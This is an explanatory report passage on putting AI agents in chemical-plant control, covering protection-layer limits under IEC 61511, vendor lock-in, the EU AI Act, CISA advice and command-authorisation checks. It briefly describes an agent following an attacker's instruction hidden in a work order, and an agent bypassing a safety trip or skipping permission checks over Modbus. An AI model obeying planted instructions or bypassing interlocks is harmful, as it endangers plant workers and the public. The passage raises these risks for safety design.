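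Experienced people also notice things that no instrument measures, such as a pump that sounds wrong. Machines can take over part of this. Gu describes a SUPCON robot at another chlor-alkali plant that uses a camera and an infrared sensor to check nearly 5,000 pipes on 12 electrolysers every hour for the faults it was designed to detect. No person could keep up that pace in such hot and corrosive surroundings.

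Experience can also mislead, though. The operator at Texas City had seen the level swing in earlier startups, which helped to mislead him. Having fewer people on site also puts fewer in danger if something goes wrong, which may be the best safety argument for a plant like Xingrui. It would be sensible to maintain operators' skills with regular manual control and simulator training, and to keep a crew large enough for the worst night.

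### One vendor for the model and the controls

SUPCON supplies both the model and the control system at Xingrui, as Yokogawa does at Fadhili. This helps because the vendor knows exactly how its control system handles a command, and the plant has only one company to call when something fails.

SUPCON can also supply a plant's safety instrumented system. According to its annual report, it has 31.4% of the Chinese market for these systems and 68.5% of the market for control systems in chemical plants. One selling point of its safety system is that engineers can configure it together with the control system. Separate hardware would still protect the plant if a controller failed. But if an engineer entered the wrong range for a pressure transmitter in the shared configuration, the model, the controller and the trip could all use the same wrong pressure. LOPA would then multiply probabilities that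 are not independent. Buying the safety system from another company, or at least having a separate team configure and test it, would reduce this risk.

SUPCON offers subscriptions whose fee can depend on results, and all 27 companies in the group that owns Xingrui have switched to subscriptions for their industrial software. A fee based on steam savings would reward the vendor for running a plant closer to its limits, but the vendor would lose no money over a near miss unless the contract included a penalty.

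A customer also becomes more dependent once its staff has shrunk. A plant with 80 people that needs 260 to run without the model can't easily cancel its subscription. SUPCON says that its data platform prevents lock-in, and Gu reports that TPT can work with a plant's existing control system. These features help with the software but don't replace the missing staff.

A large vendor could collect evidence that no single plant can. CFi.CN reports that SUPCON's autonomous-plant system is in use in 29 branches of industry. In a year and a half, a hundred comparable units could together accumulate the 150 years of trouble-free running that one column would need. To use these records as evidence, SUPCON would have to log every command that a limit or an operator stopped, keep the records of different model versions separate, and let someone outside the company do the counting.

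## What safety standards and laws require

A plant that lets an agent send commands has to redo part of its safety analysis. In the process industries, this analysis usually follows IEC 61511, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard on safety instrumented systems and the protection layers around them. A more general standard, IEC 61508, covers how safety equipment and software are developed in any industry. Regulators commonly treat both standards as good practice, though neither is a law. The current editions predate today's language models, but several of their rules apply well to agents.

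### Adding an agent under IEC 61511

The analysis starts with a list of what can go wrong, including failures of the basic control system, since these can start an accident. The safety consultancy Kenexis discusses this complication, along with security risks, in its podcast on the standard. An agent adds new entries to the list for the stirred reactor in the earlier examples. It might raise the setpoint when the reactor is already hot, or follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a work order.

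Engineers then check whether one cause could disable several protection layers at once. Shared networks, operator screens and bypass switches are typical weak points. An agent with an engineer's login might change a setpoint and bypass the trip, so one wrong decision could cause an emergency and remove the protection against it. The simplest remedy is to deny the agent's account write access to the safety instrumented system.

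Management of change means reviewing a modification before making it. A conventional controller may run for years without modification, but an agent can behave differently after a new model version, an edited prompt or a corrected drawing, so each of these needs a review. IEC 61511 also calls for independent assessments of the safety instrumented system. Lundteigen writes in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that one is mandatory before start-up and others follow at regular intervals, for example every five years. If hosted models last about 14 months, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a plant would go through four of them between two assessments, so the reviews of individual changes have to catch most of the problems.

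### The most a validator can claim

Under IEC 61511, a plant may claim that a protection layer in its basic control system reduces risk by a factor of at most 10. Ed Marszal, who heads Kenexis and sits on a committee that develops the standard, stresses that this is a ceiling. To claim it, the plant has to show that the layer suits the particular hazard, works independently, and is tested, documented and protected from tampering.

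Another rule allows at most two items in one accident scenario to depend on the basic control system. Marszal's example is a fired heater, where a flame heats liquid in a tube that can burst if the flow stops. If a failed flow controller stops the flow, that failure is one of the two items. The plant may then count either the operator's response to a high-temperature alarm or an automatic cut to minimum flame as protection, but not both. If a pump outside the control system fails instead, the plant may count both.

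In the opening example, an agent that made one decision an hour needed a validator that reduced the accident rate by a factor of about 44. The agent's harmful setpoint reaches the valve through the basic control system, so on a cautious reading it takes the first of the two places allowed for that system. A validator in ordinary control software takes the second, and can be credited with reducing the accident rate by a factor of at most 10. An alarm on the same system then gets no credit, even if an operator still responds to it.

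| Case from the opening example | Factor the validator must supply | Accident rate with a credit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 44 | 4.4 times the target |
| An audit brings the relief valve to 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.44 times the target |
| The relief valve is too small for the runaway | 440 | 44 times the target |

Under the original assumptions, the validator alone can't reduce the risk enough, however well it performs in tests. The reactor would still burst about once in 2,300 years. Auditing the relief valve would reduce the risk enough. So would letting the agent decide only every five hours, if the share of harmful decisions stayed the same.

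A plant that wants to claim a risk reduction factor above 10 for the validator has to design and manage it fully under IEC 61511. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers factors of 10 to 100, SIL 2 covers 100 to 1,000, and each further level adds another factor of ten. A factor of 44 therefore needs SIL 1. That seems feasible for a short list of fixed rules on separate hardware, but much harder for a validator that relies on a digital twin of the whole plant.

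Even the factor of 10 requires some separation. Unlike Bridges and colleagues, Marszal would let two items in one control system share the processor, but not the sensors, cards or valves. A validator that reads the reactor temperature from the control loop's thermometer breaks this rule. A validator also isn't independent if it runs on the control system's hot backup, a second controller that takes over when the first fails, because the two controllers share parts and can share undetected faults.

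The shared processor is also why the maximum is two layers. Suppose it fails on one demand in 500. Two layers that each reduce risk by a factor of 10 can still reduce it by close to 100 together. A third would raise the calculated reduction to 1,000, but layers that depend on this processor cannot reduce risk by more than a factor of 500.

### Artificial intelligence in safety software

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. According to Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI in software at SIL 1 and lists it as "not recommended" at higher levels. Lundteigen explains that "not recommended" means the standard strongly advises against a technique, and a developer who uses it anyway should justify the choice. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) therefore overstates the restriction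 when it says AI was previously forbidden in this field.

Part 7 of the same edition is more permissive, stating that AI may efficiently support "supervisory actions" in diverse channels, where a differently built system does the same job alongside it. A validator with a factor of 44 would also fall in SIL 1, the only level at which the standard does not advise against AI. It would still have to meet the standard's other requirements for specification and testing, which would be very hard for a language model acting as a judge.

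A third edition is close to publication. According to IEC (2026), voting on its general and software parts closed on 13 November 2026, and the software part adds requirements for regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. It would be sensible to do this after every update to an agent's model or prompt.

The new edition sorts AI software into technology classes. Engineers can develop and check class I software with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate set of methods is known for class III. In the draft scope published as BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the standard applies to class I, and to class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, engineers can use the standard to rate only the hardware that runs the software. A large language model probably belongs in class III, while a small neural network with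 a few inputs might qualify for class II.

The classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024). As a technical report, it offers guidance and sets no requirements, but its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, the first part of TS 22440 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The second case applies to an agent in a plant with an ordinary trip.

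TS 22440 is still unfinished. The comment period for the third part, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the document as under development. The new IEC 61508 may refer developers of class II software to requirements in a specification they can't yet buy.

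The hydrogen paper also shows how the guidance grades an AI system by its use. The levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety system, to D, where it has no influence on the safety function. The paper's AI predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a room and informs the operators. It counts as level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. An agent that changes setpoints can hardly count as level D, even if it has no access to the trip. Each harmful setpoint may place a demand on the trip, so the agent affects how often the safety function has to work.

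### Official advice on language models in plants

The most direct advice comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, issued on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers and instruments that run physical equipment. The agencies conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can hallucinate.

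They don't define a safety decision. Choosing how to cool an overheating reactor surely is one, which would rule out much of what the fault-recovery agents do. Adjusting a reflux flow to save steam looks like an economic decision, but it can become a safety decision if the reflux drum is leaking.

For other decisions, the agencies advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delays. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. This advice covers machine learning in general, so it applies to Yokogawa's reinforcement-learning agents as well as to language models.

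The agencies also want every AI-controlled process to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds for when to do so. Plants should log the AI's decisions under the AI's own identity, and operators should keep up their manual skills. Vendors should tell customers when they find signs that their AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately. Such disclosures would partly make up for the lack of reports on blocked commands.

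The agencies prefer plants to send data out of the control network and to give AI systems no permanent access back into it. An adviser such as Honeywell's can work this way, but an agent that changes setpoints needs access back into the network. The plant would have to open one narrow path for it and put the validator on that path.

All of this is voluntary. BP, which owned the Texas City refinery at the time of the explosion, was one of the companies that contributed.

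### When the EU AI Act applies

The main duties in the EU AI Act apply to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers of these systems must have a risk management system and a quality management system, and the AI must meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include chemical production. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) quotes the list as covering safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list would therefore not cover an agent in an acetone plant, but it might cover one that protects a boiler on a chemical site if the boiler also heats a nearby town.

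An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law regulates, such as pressure equipment, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. An AI-based pressure limiter sold with a reactor vessel could qualify. An agent that the plant later connects to its control system usually would not, because it isn't part of the vessel. However, the Act's 2024 text also treats a component as a safety component if its malfunction endangers people or property. A supplier that sells an agent for handling dangerous faults would therefore find it harder to argue that the agent has no safety role.

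So the agent in the opening example could cause accidents without being classed as high-risk under the Act. The validator has a safety role, but if it consists only of rules written by people, it probably doesn't legally count as AI. Ordinary industrial safety law still applies to the plant in both cases.

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2026, according to a reference in *ARC-2* (2026). In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed delaying the start to no later than 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for products. The binding dates are those in the amended Act, and guides written before July 2026 may give the old ones.

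Suppliers normally show compliance by following harmonised standards, which the EU recognises for this purpose. Myklebust and colleagues outline how TR 5469 could lead to TS 22440 and then to a harmonised standard. TS 22440 is still a draft, so suppliers of AI-based safety components have no finished standard in this series to follow.

### China's policy on agents

In May 2026, several Chinese government departments issued an opinion on the regulated use and innovative development of agents. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) describes it as a plan for governance, applications and industry growth that sets a safety baseline while leaving room for innovation. The article mentions no rule for hazardous chemicals. A general policy like this does not specify which valves SUPCON's model may move at Hubei Xingrui or who must approve an update.

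One software update could cause failures at many chemical plants almost at once if they use the same vendor's model. The Anthropic engineer Jeff Wu raised this risk for cars at a Shanghai conference covered by HK01, pointing out that human drivers are dangerous but don't all swerve into pedestrians at the same moment, as cars might after a faulty update. Layer of protection analysis looks at each plant separately, so it would not reveal this risk. A customer could require the vendor to try each update at a single site first, and could keep the old version ready.

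### Well-formed and authorised commands

Plant networks can check who sent a command and whether its format is correct. In *A Setpoint Write Is Not Actuation*, Das (2026), an independent inventor in India, argues that these checks are not enough because a correctly signed command may still be unapproved. Das proposes a further check just before the command takes effect.

In the main example, an agent sends a request to set pressure controller PIC-12 to 8.0 bar. A separate program checks the value against its permitted range, confirms that the controller accepts remote commands, and checks for open interlocks and a valid work permit. If every check passes, the program issues a single-use permission that expires after five seconds. The permission includes a digest, a short code calculated from the device, value, unit and operating mode.

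The last component that can reject the command recalculates the digest from the command it receives. If the value has changed to 18.0 bar, the digests differ and nothing is written to the controller. The same permission is also invalid for controller PIC-13, and for PIC-12 if someone sends the command a second time. The component also rejects the command if a worker has locked the equipment out for maintenance while the command was waiting.

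This would catch errors that a validator earlier in the chain can't detect, such as a value that changes after approval. ADMIT checks whether the agent has enough evidence and authority to act. Neither the digest nor the permission depends on what the action will do to the process, so the lower level setpoint in the leaking-drum scenario would have received a valid permission and drained the drum just as fast.

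The check also works only if the agent cannot bypass it. Many plants still use Modbus, an old protocol in which a command can be little more than a number written to an address. If the agent's computer can reach the controller over Modbus, it can skip the permission. Das wants plants to close such paths or at least list them.

Das expects the check to take no more than a few milliseconds but reports no tests. The document is an internet draft, not a standard. Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and this one expires on 28 February 2027 unless Das renews it. Das also lists a related patent application, which a plant would want to look into before adopting the scheme.

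### Safety roles for components that nobody can fully verify

Engineers disagree about whether a learned model may have any safety role or only roles in which its failure does no harm.

The stricter view starts from how developers show that safety software is safe. They can measure how often a valve fails, but software doesn't wear out, so they follow more rigorous methods for higher SILs and treat those methods as evidence. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that such methods are not sufficient for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it will learn. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), a comment on TR 5469, calls it an open question how to verify machine learning components for safety-critical use. On this view, the hydrogen system has the right design because the shutdown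 works whatever the AI predicts.

People who would allow more can point to TR 5469 and the draft of TS 22440, which both cover AI inside a safety function. Myklebust and colleagues expect such use only in rare cases. They show an arrangement from TR 5469 in which a supervisor compares the AI's output with a safe range and either restricts the output or switches to a simpler backup. The AI itself needs less verification because the supervisor and the backup provide the safety guarantee, so the arrangement arguably supports the stricter view.

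A better argument is that engineers already trust something they can't verify. The opening example credits an operator's response to an alarm with a factor of 10, even though nobody can prove what an operator will do. If a model does as well in the same tests, it seems inconsistent to give it no credit. But the comparison is limited because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses, while different operators make different mistakes.

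Testing could support relying on a component for modest risk reduction. If the component handles 29 random, representative demands in a row without failing, its probability of failure on demand is below 0.1 with 95% confidence, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of at least 10. Showing a factor of 44 takes about 130 such demands, and a factor of 1,000 takes about 3,000. A simulator could run that many, but representative demands are hard to obtain. Even if Schall's 43 test proposals had been a random sample, they would support a factor of at most about 15. Operating experience accumulates far more slowly. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that safety devices should have 30 million hours of operation across at least ten applications. The AI at Yokkaichi has about 35,000 hours.

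AI failures are also less often harmless than the stricter view implies. The hydrogen predictor can't block the shutdown, but an operator who believes a wrong forecast might send a colleague into a room that is filling with gas. Even an AI that can only shut the plant down early can add risk, because every false shutdown leads to a restart, and the Texas City explosion happened during a startup.

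For now, it seems reasonable to let a learned model add protection but never remove any, and to claim no risk reduction for it. The plant then has to meet its risk target without the model, and its hazard analysis has to count the model's false alarms and unnecessary shutdowns as events that can start an accident.
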